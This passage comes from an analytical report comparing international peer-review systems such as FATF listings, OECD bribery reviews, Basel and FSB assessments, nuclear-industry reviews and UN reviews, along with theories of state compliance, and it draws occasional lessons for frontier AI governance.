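Some of the assessors' reasoning is open to argument. Singapore's police must open an investigation whenever they have reason to suspect an arrestable offence, so thousands of small scam cases swell the total and lower the share that reaches court. The assessors acknowledged this. Singapore also considers fraud its greatest laundering threat, and a government that ignored scam victims to pursue foreign syndicates would struggle to justify that to its public. The assessors replied, in effect, that pursuing money mules uses up resources and that they had seen no evidence of it systematically disrupting the syndicates behind them. Singapore has a weaker defence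 for the short sentences its courts imposed.

The S$3 billion case also shows that assessors can judge the same case differently under different outcomes. They treated it as an example of weak punishment under Outcome 7 but as a success under Outcome 8, which covers asset recovery. The case helped Singapore earn a grade of "substantial" on Outcome 8. The country confiscated about S$3.9 billion in total between 2020 and 2024.

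### Follow-up for most countries

The report ends with a list of "key recommended actions", which the FATF expects a country to complete fully or largely within three years. Singapore has 12, three for each outcome graded moderate. On money laundering cases, it should give priority to complex, high-value investigations, pursue local directors and professional intermediaries who help launderers, and make sentences a stronger deterrent.

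How closely anyone checks depends on the grades. A country goes into enhanced follow-up if any of these applies:

- It has five or more "partially compliant" grades, or a single "non-compliant" one.
- It is only partially compliant with any of six core Recommendations. These cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, United Nations sanctions on terrorists, checks on customers, record-keeping and reports of suspicious transactions.
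- Its effectiveness is moderate on six or more outcomes, or low on any.

Singapore received two partially compliant grades, neither on a core Recommendation, and four moderate grades. It therefore went into regular follow-up, but two more moderate grades would have ruled that out.

In enhanced follow-up, experts from other members analyse the country's progress after three years. If the country has not done enough, the FATF sends a high-level mission to meet ministers. It can then issue a public statement and eventually consider suspending or withdrawing the country's membership.

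Regular follow-up is much lighter. The country reports on its own progress, and nobody analyses what it says about effectiveness unless the plenary asks. The plenary may ask when a country admits that it has fallen short, which could discourage countries from being candid.

### Onto the grey list and off it

The worst results send a country to the International Co-operation Review Group, which monitors members and non-members alike. Any one of four results is enough:

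- 15 or more of the 40 technical grades are "partially compliant" or "non-compliant".
- Three or more of the six core Recommendations have one of those grades.
- Effectiveness is low or moderate on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, and low on at least two of them.
- Effectiveness is low on six or more outcomes.

In the fourth round, the first threshold was 20 such grades, and South Africa had exactly 20 in 2021. A member government can also nominate a country based on direct knowledge, for instance that the country consistently fails to cooperate in investigations. Countries that stay outside the FATF and its regional bodies also face review.

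A referred country is not automatically listed. The group gives priority to FATF members, high-income countries and countries with more than US$10 billion in broad money, which is roughly cash plus bank deposits. It can leave aside the poorest countries, even those above that threshold, if it agrees that they pose no significant risk. Otherwise, they normally have two years to improve before the group reviews their progress, while other countries have one. Smaller economies wait in a pool, from which the group can call them up at any time. The FATF uses this filter to concentrate on countries that could affect the international financial system. A small country with terrible grades may therefore never appear on the grey list, so the list does not show which countries have the weakest systems.

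A country that completes its key actions during the observation period leaves the process without being listed. Otherwise, officials from other governments draw up a revised plan with deadlines, in consultation with the country, and the FATF asks for a high-level political commitment. Once the government has agreed and the plenary has adopted the plan, the FATF publicly names the country on what is known as the grey list. The FATF does not ask banks to apply extra checks to grey-listed countries, so any economic cost comes from how others react.

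To get off the list, the country must finish the plan. A team of at least five reviewers then visits, usually for two days, to confirm that the reforms are in place and that the government intends to keep them. If the team is satisfied, the FATF can remove the country at a following plenary.

### The black list

If a country refuses to commit to its plan or makes too little progress, the FATF can issue harsher public statements about it. The FATF first asks its members to tell their financial institutions to apply enhanced due diligence, which means finding out more about customers and transactions connected with the country and monitoring them more closely. If this fails, it can call for countermeasures. Members might stop the country's banks from opening branches, limit financial dealings with the country, or make their own banks review and, if necessary, end relationships with banks there.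 The FATF has called for countermeasures against North Korea and Iran. When it added Myanmar to the black list in October 2022, it asked only for enhanced due diligence.

Each of these statements needs consensus in the plenary. The consensus rule makes it hard for a country to negotiate a better grade, but it can also let a country's allies in the plenary protect it by blocking a statement.

Members have to carry out these calls through their own laws. Recommendation 19 says they should be able to do so, and assessors grade them on it as they do on any other Recommendation. Singapore's grade was "largely compliant".

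## How do other peer reviews differ from this model?

Few other peer reviews can lead to a consequence as severe as the FATF's black list. In most, the worst outcome is a critical report, and the nuclear industry keeps even those reports from the public. Each of the reviews below lacks some part of the FATF's system, so comparing them is useful to anyone designing a new body.

### The OECD: a binding treaty without a penalty

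The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention of 1997 requires its 46 parties to criminalize bribing foreign officials to win business abroad. Unlike the FATF's Recommendations, it is binding in international law, and the parties must also take part in monitoring. But no court hears complaints against a country that neglects the Convention, and the OECD cannot impose fines. The Working Group on Bribery, which includes all the parties, relies on peer review instead.

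The Working Group reviews countries in phases. Phase 1 compared each country's statutes with the Convention, and Phase 2 looked at how countries applied them. Phase 4, which began in 2016, focuses on enforcement and on weaknesses found in earlier phases. The FATF grades law and practice separately in a single report, while the Working Group has gradually moved from reviewing law to reviewing practice over 25 years.

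Under the Phase 4 guide (OECD, 2023), two countries lead each review and send two experts each. At least one of the two countries should have a legal system similar to that of the country under review. Every party leads two reviews per cycle. The visit takes two to four days, compared with about three weeks for the FATF. The team meets prosecutors, judges, companies and campaigners. Government officials may sit in on the meetings with people from outside government if they do not intervene, whereas FATF assessors can ask them to leave. Letting officials attend is a weakness. Participants at a June 2026 consultation warned that people who report enforcement failures risk retaliation in some countries (Bonucci and Daniel, 2026, *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle*).

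The examiners need details of individual cases to judge whether prosecutors investigate seriously or spare well-connected companies. But a country may withhold information protected by its secrecy laws, and can offer alternatives such as describing a case orally or removing the names. The examiners also depend heavily on enforcement statistics that governments compile themselves. Bonucci and Daniel point out that these are least reliable when a country has stopped enforcing the law or reports selectively. They want the Working Group to compare official figures with press reports, the work of campaigners and the observations of defence lawyers.

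The Working Group adopts its reports by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can have its views included but cannot veto the text. The debate is confidential, but the report is public, and the country must publish at least the summary and recommendations in its own language within two months. The Working Group does not grade the country, but two years later it marks each recommendation as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented.

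A country that keeps failing may face any of 11 measures listed in the guide. They range from more frequent reports to a visit by senior officials and a public statement. The strongest is probably a public warning that the country's companies may deserve extra scrutiny from those who deal with them, which resembles the FATF's black list. The Working Group must first warn the country in private.

These measures work best on governments that care what the other members think. Bonucci and Daniel write that the United States, historically the most active enforcer, has cut its foreign bribery cases and its engagement with the Working Group since early 2025. Supporters of the change argued that strict enforcement handicaps American exporters. The Convention prohibits national economic interest from influencing investigations or prosecutions, so the legal position is fairly clear, but none of the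 11 measures seems likely to worry the US government. The Working Group is designing Phase 5 on a tight budget, and its members complain of too many overlapping reviews.

### Finance: checking the rules without checking the supervisors

Since 2012, the Basel Committee has assessed whether its members' published banking rules match the Basel text. These reviews are much narrower than the FATF's and cover only what the FATF calls technical compliance. The Basel Committee's *Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) excludes how well supervisors apply the rules, which the IMF and the World Bank examine separately.

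The Basel review can give a more exact answer because its question is narrow. The country first assesses itself. For the latest capital rules, a team then compares the country's regulations with the standard line by line. The team typically has six experts from other member agencies, plus a leader. Two assessors cover each part. The first flags anything that might be weaker than the Basel text, and the second removes differences that are only in wording.

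The team then uses data from a sample of banks to estimate how much each remaining difference matters. For example, if a country lets its banks treat a type of loan as safer than Basel allows, the team calculates how much this raises the banks' reported capital ratios. If the banks make few such loans, the effect is small, but the team must also consider whether it could become significant within three years. The sampled banks should normally hold at least 60 per cent of the assets of all the banks that the standard covers.

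There are four grades: compliant, largely compliant, partially non-compliant and non-compliant. A country cannot make up for a weak rule with a strict one elsewhere, and its overall grade should normally be at most one step above its lowest component grade. In 2025 the Committee softened the name of the third grade from "materially non-compliant" to "partially non-compliant". To prevent misunderstanding, its press releases now also state where a grade falls on the scale. In December 2025, Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) repeated the Committee's explanation that the UK's grade was one notch below the highest.

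The country can still change its rules during the review. Amendments count if they are final by a cut-off date about two and a half months before publication. The Committee can postpone that date, ordinarily by no more than three months, if a delay would produce materially better rules. The preliminary grades stay confidential during this time, and even the expert group that oversees the method sees the draft report without them. A government can therefore correct a fault before the public learns what grade it would have received, and the report lists the corrections.

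The Committee approves the report by consensus, and the country may comment but has no part in the decision. A poor grade brings no penalty beyond publication. The grade stays on the Committee's website until the country improves its rules and the Committee agrees to raise it. Members could otherwise avoid a bad grade by never finishing their rules, so any member that has not published all its final rules under the latest capital standards by 1 January 2028 will automatically appear as non-compliant until it does.

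The FSB requires its members to undergo peer review, according to its *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms*. Country reviews cover a few topics in one member's financial system, while thematic reviews compare many members on a single topic. Officials from other members conduct the reviews with help from FSB staff, and the FSB publishes the results without overall grades.

Even so, a thematic review can amount to a ranking. In October 2026 the FSB published a review, led by a deputy governor of the Bank of Spain, of emergency public funding for failing banks. The Standard's *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding* reports that fewer than half of the jurisdictions had arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and quick to use. *FSB'den 19 ülkeye uyarı*, in the Turkish business newspaper Dünya, names the four out of 19 that were fully aligned: the United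 States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Hong Kong. Readers could easily identify the other 15 from that list.

The FSB has also begun to doubt how well its monitoring works. At the request of South Africa, then the G20 chair, it appointed its former chair Randal Quarles to lead a review. His interim report, the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), found much progress but also a trend of delayed or stalled reforms, despite 15 years of active monitoring. Quarles left the reasons for later. In March 2026 the FSB said the next phase would look for the causes of the slowdown, and a second report that year covered how the FSB could design policies that members are more likely to carry out. This focus is sensible because FSB members adopt recommendations by consensus. A government that delays is therefore usually failing to do something it agreed to, and reporting the delay again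 may not add much.

### Firms that review firms

In the nuclear industry, companies have reviewed one another for more than 40 years. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) was founded at a meeting in Moscow in May 1989, three years after Chernobyl. Governments are not members of WANO, although some member companies are state-owned.

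WANO sends a team from outside the operating company to compare a plant with what it calls standards of excellence, which are meant to exceed the legal minimum. These visits traditionally take place every four years, and WANO also reviews the company's headquarters every six years. According to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*, WANO now also collects about 60 indicators each quarter from more than 400 reactor units, including signs of future trouble such as a growing maintenance backlog.

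After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, WANO began rating each plant's safety numerically against the rest of the industry worldwide. The rating goes to the company's chief executive, and Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) describes it as confidential. The review results are on a members-only website, and WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) warns companies building their first reactors that they may not yet have access to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency also sends safety teams to plants at governments' request, and shares the results across the industry once they are cleared for release.

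*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's book about INPO, is the best-known account of how secret reviews can still exert pressure. The title refers to utility executives' conclusion after Three Mile Island that an accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulators against all of them. Each company therefore had a selfish reason to care how well the others ran their reactors. INPO graded plants from 1 (the best) to 5 and kept its reports from the public, but at a yearly meeting its president showed the chief executives one another's grades. Executives who might have dismissed a critical newspaper article found it humiliating to do badly in front of people whose opinion they valued.

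A bad INPO rating could cost a company money as well as embarrass it, even though the public never saw the rating. The utilities' own mutual insurer required companies to belong to INPO and considered INPO's ratings when setting premiums.

Rees also describes a case that shows the limits of this system. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect, and people living near the plant had no way of knowing what INPO knew. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's senior management in very strong terms, and the company's two top executives left in 1988. Peer pressure helped to remove them, but only after a government agency with legal powers had acted. Rees regards the regulator as an important source of INPO's influence,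 because executives who ignored their peers could expect the regulator to get involved next.

WANO has a harder job than INPO because it deals with companies in dozens of countries, whose regulators differ in strength and independence, and no single insurer covers them all. The companies' chief executives do meet, and they share an interest in preventing another Chernobyl. But INPO's methods may not have the same force without an American regulator behind them.

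American utilities at the time also mostly had regional monopolies, so an engineer could tell another company how to fix a pump without costing their own employer customers. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling and noted that oil companies compete and guard their technology. AI developers are more like the oil companies. They would be reluctant to let a rival's engineers inspect an unreleased model, and competition authorities might object to some of what they shared. But they have a common interest in avoiding a disaster, since new laws after an accident would probably apply to all of them. Employing reviewers through a separate organisation, with a duty of secrecy, might solve part of the problem, but the organisation would still need people who understand the latest systems, and most of them work for the developers.

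### Volunteers and diplomats

Tonga has gone through two very different reviews. In 2023 other governments examined its human rights record in the Universal Periodic Review, which the United Nations runs for all its member states. In 2024 a team of health experts carried out a World Health Organization (WHO) Joint External Evaluation, which assessed how ready Tonga was for epidemics and other emergencies.

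The health evaluation checks whether a country can detect and respond to public health threats as the International Health Regulations require, and it takes place only if the government asks for it. By the end of May 2022, 116 countries had asked for one, according to WHO's *Joint external evaluation tool*. The country first scores itself on 19 subjects, such as laboratories, disease surveillance and vaccination. Experts from other countries and international organisations then visit for about a week and review the evidence with their hosts. The two sides try to agree on a score from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity) for each indicator. If they cannot, the leader of the outside team decides and explains why in the report.

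WHO published its report on Tonga in January 2025, almost nine months after the visit. The report, *Joint external evaluation of the International Health Regulations (2005) core capacities* (2025), thanks Tonga for volunteering and says all countries that go through the process deserve praise for their transparency. An FATF assessor would not include such praise, but WHO needs other governments to volunteer too.

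A country with low scores is supposed to turn the recommendations into a national plan, which donors can help pay for. A health minister may welcome a bad score as an argument for more money from donors or the finance ministry. A poor country therefore has much less reason to hide its weaknesses than it does in an FATF evaluation. But a government that expects an embarrassing result and needs no aid can choose not to request an evaluation.

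The Universal Periodic Review takes the opposite approach to membership, since the UN schedules every member state for review roughly every five years. The 47 members of the Human Rights Council formally make up the reviewing group, but any UN member can take part. Nobody visits the country, and the reviewing governments instead work from three documents: the country's own report, a compilation of information from UN bodies, and a summary of submissions from campaigners and others. The summary is important because it puts on record criticism that a government would leave out of its own report.

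The review itself is a public meeting in Geneva that lasts three and a half hours. According to UPR Info's *States under review*, the country under review has 70 minutes to speak and all the others share 140. Fifty-nine governments made recommendations to Tonga, so an equal split would have given each less than two and a half minutes. Most of the speakers are diplomats, who have to consider their country's relations with the state under review.

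Each government makes its own recommendations. The group as a whole does not decide whether the country meets a standard, so the country receives no grade, and two governments may recommend opposite things. The country then chooses which recommendations to support. Tonga supported 110 of its 173 and "noted" the other 63, a polite way of not accepting them, according to the Geneva Centre (2023), a human rights organisation. Thirteen other countries whose reviews the Council completed in early 2026 together received 2,967 recommendations and accepted 79 per cent, according to UPR Info's *UPR adoptions 61st session HRC key highlights* (2026). A high acceptance rate does not necessarily mean much will change, because a government can accept a request to "continue efforts" without doing anything differently.

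A country reports on its progress at its next review. The Council can take up cases of persistent refusal to cooperate, but it cannot impose penalties. The system's main attraction is that no state is exempt, which makes it hard for any state to claim unfair treatment. The United States put this universal participation at risk when it did not attend its review in November 2025, and the Council postponed the review by a year.

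### Confidentiality and publication

People tell reviewers more if they trust them to keep it private. A plant manager who expects a near miss to be reported in the newspaper has a reason not to mention it, and a prosecutor cannot discuss an open investigation in public. The OECD's guide to Phase 4 says that its duty to inform the public must be balanced against confidentiality "which facilitates frank evaluation of performance". Confidentiality also gives reviewers access to places and documents they could not otherwise see.

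Publishing a review lets outsiders act on it. Investors can charge more for a loan, donors can pay for a laboratory, and opposition politicians can ask a minister why nothing has happened. Outsiders can also judge the reviewers. Anyone can read the Basel Committee's reports and argue that a grade was too generous, whereas the public largely has to trust that WANO's reviews are rigorous.

The drawback is that governments start to defend themselves by contesting the wording of drafts and preparing for the criteria they know reviewers will use. Participants at the OECD's June 2026 consultation were wary of publishing short comparisons of countries, because readers treat them as league tables, which governments resist and may try to game.

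Most of these bodies compromise by publishing their conclusions but keeping the evidence and debate confidential. This protects bank data and the names of suspects. It does much less to protect a government's reputation, so a government that fears a bad report still has a reason to withhold damaging information. WANO also protects reputations, so it can expect more candour, but it must then rely on pressure from within the industry.

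INPO kept its findings from the public and gave them to the few people who could act on them, the other chief executives and the insurer. This can work well if those people have a strong interest in the result and some power over the company. It is better than full publication when the findings could help an attacker, as they might with a flaw in a reactor's security or an AI model's safeguards. But it leaves everyone else dependent on the judgement of insiders, who, judging by Peach Bottom, can wait too long to act.

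Publishing a review works only if someone cares about the findings. The Universal Periodic Review is the most open of these processes, but a government can usually ignore its recommendations without losing investors. FATF reports get so much attention largely because banks read them.

| Review | Who faces assessment? | Who assesses? | What evidence do they see? | Are there grades? | Who sees the results? | What follows a bad result? |
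|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD Working Group on Bribery | 46 parties to a binding convention | Experts from two other parties, with OECD staff | Questionnaires, interviews and case details, within the limits of national secrecy laws | Not for the country; later, a mark for each recommendation | The public | Extra reports, missions, public statements or a warning about the country's companies |
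| Basel Committee | Members' banking rules | Experts from other member agencies | Regulations, a self-assessment and data from banks | Yes, four grades | The public, once the grades are final | The grade stays online until the rules improve |
| Financial Stability Board | Member jurisdictions | Officials from other members, with FSB staff | Mainly information from national authorities | No overall grade | The public | Recommendations and further monitoring |
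| World Association of Nuclear Operators | Companies and their nuclear plants | Staff from other operators | Plant visits, interviews and quarterly performance data | Yes, a confidential number | Members only; the rating goes to the chief executive | Pressure from other chief executives |
| WHO Joint External Evaluation | States that volunteer | Experts from other countries and international organisations | A self-assessment, documents, discussions and a visit | Yes, from 1 to 5 on each indicator | Usually the public | A national plan and possibly money from donors |
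| UN Universal Periodic Review | All UN member states | Any other UN member state | Three written reports and a public meeting, with no visit | No | The public | Questions at the next review |

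## Why would a government follow a rule that does not bind it?

Some rules are worth following even if nobody checks. If most countries' banks send payments in one message format, a country whose banks use another mainly hurts itself. Economists call this a coordination problem, in which each party wants to do what the others do and nobody gains by quietly departing from the rule. The parties may argue fiercely about which rule to adopt, as the firms in Büthe and Mattli's study did over product standards. Once they agree, compliance should be high without reviews or penalties.

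The FATF and the Basel Committee often ask for more than this. They want governments to spend money, offend an industry or turn away business, and researchers disagree about why governments comply.

### Governments that try and fail

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) assumes that states generally mean to keep their commitments. The paper is about treaties, but much of its reasoning also applies to non-binding rules. Governments have too little time to reconsider every commitment, so officials usually follow an established rule until something changes. States also help to write the rules, often over several years, and the final text tends to reflect what they are willing to do. The paper also argues that governments feel obliged to obey international law, but this argument applies less well to non-binding standards because they are not law.

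On this view, states usually break rules because the text is ambiguous, they lack the capacity to comply, or the necessary changes take time, and seldom out of defiance. Four years after governments signed the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully met the requirement to report their consumption of those chemicals. A group of experts found that most of the others were developing countries, which generally could not comply without technical help.

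If this managerial school, as its critics call it, is right, failures should be most common in poor countries and under complicated rules, and advice, money and patience should work better than punishment. Singapore's 2026 results only partly fit these predictions. The doubts about its newest laws will be resolved with time, but Singapore, with its courts and prosecutors, has the capacity to punish money launderers more severely.

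### Reputation, markets and powerful states

Officials may also comply because they dislike looking bad. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) studied the US government's annual report on human trafficking, which rates other countries' efforts to stop it. They describe three ways a poor rating can lead to a new law. Campaigners can use it against the government at home. It can embarrass the responsible minister or department into seeking a better result before the next report. Investors, donors and other outsiders can react to it. They found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report covered them, and also when they were on its watch list.

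If this explanation is right, governments will sometimes reform even when no money is at stake, and they will hurry to do so before the next assessment. The trafficking report is an imperfect test of this, because the state that issues the ratings is also the world's most powerful. Kelley and Simmons acknowledge that a rating's influence depends on the issuer's standing, which often rests partly on material power.

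The political scientist Julia Morse puts more weight on money. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, Morse (2019) argues that a list can change policy through markets if the assessor is credible and the monitored countries compete for capital. In a talk about her later book, *The Bankers Blacklist*, she explained why banks care about the FATF's list. Regulators require banks to examine risky customers more closely and fine banks that don't. Fines for weak anti-money-laundering controls came to almost $2 billion in 2021. But banks have to work out for themselves which customers are risky. The FATF's list has a clear threshold, so banks can put it directly into their risk models.

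Customers in listed countries then face delays and higher charges, and some foreign banks stop doing business there. Banks in those countries, which would normally resist new regulation, begin to lobby for it. If Morse is right, reform should come fastest in countries that depend heavily on foreign banks. Researchers disagree about how strongly markets react. Morse finds that international banks moved resources away from listed states, but *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2021) reports results that cast doubt on the market explanation.

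Concern about what foreign investors think can encourage compliance even without a list. According to *Regulatory interdependence in global finance* (2020), large banks and regulators in poorer countries adopt international banking standards partly to improve their reputation with investors and foreign regulators.

Simmons (2001), in *The International Politics of Harmonization*, argues that most of the convergence in financial rules during the 1980s and 1990s was not really cooperative. The United States and the United Kingdom dominated finance so heavily that they could choose rules to suit themselves and leave everyone else to react. The outcome depended on whether other countries had a reason to copy the new rule, and on how much it harmed the dominant centres if they did not. Where other countries preferred to differ and this harmed the dominant centres, those centres applied political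 pressure and used international bodies to increase it. Money laundering seems to fit this last case, because a small financial centre can earn fees by asking few questions while the victims of the crimes live elsewhere.

One would then expect compliance to follow the interests of the largest markets, and those markets to comply only when it suits them. Verdier (2013), in *The Political Economy of International Financial Regulation*, reaches the compatible conclusion that initiatives usually succeeded when regulators, the financial industry or the great powers strongly supported them and the others did not resist. He adds that great powers tend to prefer informal arrangements because they would find it harder to get their way in strong collective institutions.

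### A simple compliance condition

These explanations can all be partly true, and a simple inequality shows how they fit together. A government complies when

C < B + q(M + R)

Here C is the cost of complying, including the political damage from upsetting people who profit from the present situation. B is the benefit the country gets from its own compliance, even if nobody checks. It excludes any gains from other countries' compliance that the country would get whether or not it complied. The chance that reviewers find and publish a failure is q. M is the loss the country would then suffer in markets, for example through more expensive loans or slower payments. R is the loss of reputation, expressed as the amount the government would pay to avoid it.

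The table applies the condition to two imaginary countries, using invented figures. The large economy is ten times the size of the small one, so its costs, benefits and reputational loss are ten times as large. The large economy's M is zero because foreign banks and investors would lose too much by avoiding it.

| Invented figures, in millions of dollars a year | Small open economy | Large economy |
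|---|---|---|
| C, cost of complying | 100 | 1,000 |
| B, direct benefit | 30 | 300 |
| q, chance that reviewers find and publish a failure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| M, market loss | 200 | 0 |
| R, reputational loss | 20 | 200 |
| B + q(M + R) | 140 | 400 |
| Does the government comply? | Yes, since 100 is less than 140 | No, since 1,000 is more than 400 |

The small country complies mainly because of M. Without it, the right-hand side would fall to 40 and the government would ignore the rule. The government would also stop complying if q fell below about 0.32, so the reviewers' competence matters a good deal.

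Better reviewers would not change the large country's decision. Even if they were certain to find and publish every failure, the right-hand side would reach only 500. With q at 0.5, the government would comply only if R were seven times greater, the rule became less burdensome, or someone persuaded the government that the rule was worth following for its own sake. The US retreat from foreign bribery enforcement since early 2025 looks like a real case of this kind.

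In a coordination problem, a government gains more from following the rule than it gives up, so other pressures hardly matter. The managerial school is mostly concerned with the difficulty of complying, which can be insurmountable for a government without trained staff but which technical help can reduce. Kelley and Simmons stress reputation, though the third route they describe also involves market pressure, which is Morse's emphasis. A powerful state can increase market pressure by restricting access to its own markets. Other kinds of pressure, such as a threat to cut military aid, belong in a separate category.

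The condition simplifies in two ways. First, the values of q, M and R are the government's own estimates, so a finance minister who fears a market reaction may push a law through parliament even if banks would barely have reacted to the listing. This makes it hard to infer from a reform that markets actually penalised any country. Second, the condition treats the government as a single actor, but the cost of a new rule may fall on company formation agents while the embarrassment falls on the minister who has to explain the country's grade.

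### Does high compliance only mean that the rules are easy?

The best-known challenge to the managerial school's optimism is *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). It describes a hypothetical school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music lessons have done harm. She counts the mistakes at concerts in her own district and in one that made no cuts, and finds few in either. She concludes that orchestras do not need to rehearse, overlooking the possibility that the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier music.

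Governments choose which agreements to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating rules they expect everyone to break. A high rate of compliance may therefore mean only that the rules require little more than governments would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues call the size of the change an agreement requires its "depth", and argue that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

They illustrate this with a model of two countries that each charge a 100 per cent tariff and agree to reduce it. If one cheats by raising its tariff again, the other punishes it by withdrawing its own cut for a number of periods. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. Threatening two periods of punishment can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but at an interest rate of 5 per cent per period, even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than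 about 37 per cent. The exact numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but in general a deeper rule widens the gap between C and B, so q(M + R) has to grow as well.

This objection allows that rules can be enforced without courts or formal sanctions. Downs and colleagues suspect that the most effective enforcement is often decentralised, and banks withdrawing from a grey-listed country would be an example. Whatever form enforcement takes, the offender must lose at least as much as it gained by breaking the rule.

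Chayes and Chayes had already answered a version of this charge. They accept that negotiators often settle for undemanding rules that everyone can accept, but say that governments can tighten these rules as they gain experience. The first ozone agreement, in 1985, required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol required a 50 per cent cut in consumption of the main ozone-damaging chemicals by 2000, and in 1990 the parties agreed to phase them out by then.

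Downs and colleagues read the ozone case differently. They cite economists who concluded that the Protocol largely recorded reductions that polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the cuts came before ratification. This objection is serious but not decisive, since some companies may have cut early because they expected the rules. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the agreement, so both schools can find support in the same treaty.

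Compliance figures cannot settle the argument either. Downs and colleagues present good compliance as the managerial school's main finding, but Chayes and Chayes themselves call it an assumption that nobody can verify. They ask how a statistician would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also point out that members of the international whaling convention fully complied with quotas that were so high that the whale population crashed.

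The case of oil tankers is more informative, because the rules changed while the industry stayed much the same. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but tankers discharged roughly three to thirty times the limit. Governments then began requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. The equipment was expensive, but compliance was almost perfect. Managerial scholars treat this as a success for transparency, since an inspector can see whether a ship has the right tanks. Downs and colleagues reply that ports could also detain a ship without the proper certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both are probably right. The new rule raised q and M together, so its success is weak evidence of what either would have achieved alone.

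On balance, Downs and colleagues are more convincing where a rule is burdensome. Trade agreements gained stronger enforcement as they became more demanding, and the FATF has relied on public lists while asking more of countries. The long delays over Basel III, which has little beyond published grades to support it, fit the same pattern. But Downs and colleagues admit that there are exceptions. The United States and the Soviet Union made deep cuts in nuclear weapons without much provision for enforcement, at a time when Soviet politics was changing completely. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, though they say policymakers know far less about how to bring those changes about.

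### When a rule holds by itself

One way to tell what kind of problem a rule addresses is to ask whether a government would comply if every other country did and nobody could check on it. If it would, the problem is one of coordination, and a non-binding standard may be enough. If it would not, each government gains by breaking the rule, or "defecting", although all of them would be worse off if everyone did so, and the standard must be backed by some further reason to comply.

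Verdier's review of financial regulation identifies five aims that regulators have pursued through informal networks. They largely succeeded at two: helping one another with supervision and investigations, and removing differences between national rules that hindered cross-border business. They struggled to raise standards in countries with strong domestic opposition, such as offshore financial centres, and to keep costly safety rules like bank capital requirements from eroding. They also failed to agree on how to share the losses when an international bank collapses, so each state often seizes whatever assets it can for its own creditors.

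He had explained the pattern earlier on the international law blog Opinio Juris, in *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009). National regulators answer to politicians and industries at home, and they usually lack the authority to trade a concession on banking for one on another subject. They therefore tend either to weaken the standard or to adopt the one that powerful states want. The first Basel capital accord did raise banks' capital in the early 1990s, but banks then gradually persuaded their national regulators to apply it more loosely. Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) defends such networks with a long list of achievements that includes bank capital, though the two posts are partly describing different years.

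Many standards contain both kinds of problem. A common definition of bank capital makes it easier to compare banks, and most regulators would use one without any pressure. But a country can give its own banks an advantage by relaxing a high minimum level of capital. Standards for frontier AI would probably contain both kinds of problem too. Developers and governments could all benefit from a common format for reporting model test results. If they agreed to delay releases until safeguards were ready, however, each developer, and perhaps its government, would have a reason to get ahead by breaking the agreement.

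### How a review can raise q, M and R

q combines the chance of finding a failure with the chance of publishing it, and a body can be good at one but not the other. Visits, access to raw data and evidence from people outside the government all make discovery more likely. Xinyuan Dai, a political scientist, notes that international bodies vary greatly in how they collect such information. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, inspectors make both routine and special visits. Publication depends more on a body's own rules, and the FATF and WANO have opposite rules on it.

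A review is most likely to raise M if outsiders have their own reasons to use its result and can do so without reading the report. The FATF's list meets both conditions. A carefully worded 200-page report on a listed country might be more accurate but have no effect on markets. M also depends on the country, because investors cannot easily avoid a large economy, however it is reviewed.

To raise R, Kelley and Simmons recommend ratings that, much like league tables, are regular, compare countries directly, draw a clear line between acceptable and unacceptable performance, and reach a wide audience. INPO's meetings of chief executives showed that a wide audience is not always necessary. The rater also needs to be credible on the subject. For example, Kelley and Simmons suggest that people would take an index of economic competitiveness more seriously from Switzerland than from Russia. Ratings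 also have more effect if a particular official is clearly responsible for the result.

A government with more to lose from a bad result has more reason to hide evidence from reviewers. An increase in M or R may therefore reduce q, unless the reviewers have other sources, such as the foreign governments that the FATF consults.

The tanker rules also suggest a way around the problem of large economies. Ports detained individual ships, so the loss fell on the operator rather than the country where the ship was registered. The United States and China, home to the leading AI developers, are large enough that M for either country as a whole may be close to zero. M could still be substantial for a single developer if foreign customers or regulators refused to accept its models without a satisfactory review.

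## Does being listed cost a country money, and does the cost produce reform?

Economists have tried to measure the market loss that follows a bad review, and the FATF's lists provide the most material. Supporters of the lists usually argue that a listing costs a country money, that the cost pushes its government to pass laws, and that the laws reduce money laundering. Researchers have studied the cost a good deal, the laws less, and money laundering itself very little.

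### Why the cost is hard to isolate

The FATF lists countries with weak controls, and these countries often have other problems that deter investors, such as corruption or bad economic policy. Simply comparing listed and unlisted countries would therefore overstate the harm done by listing.

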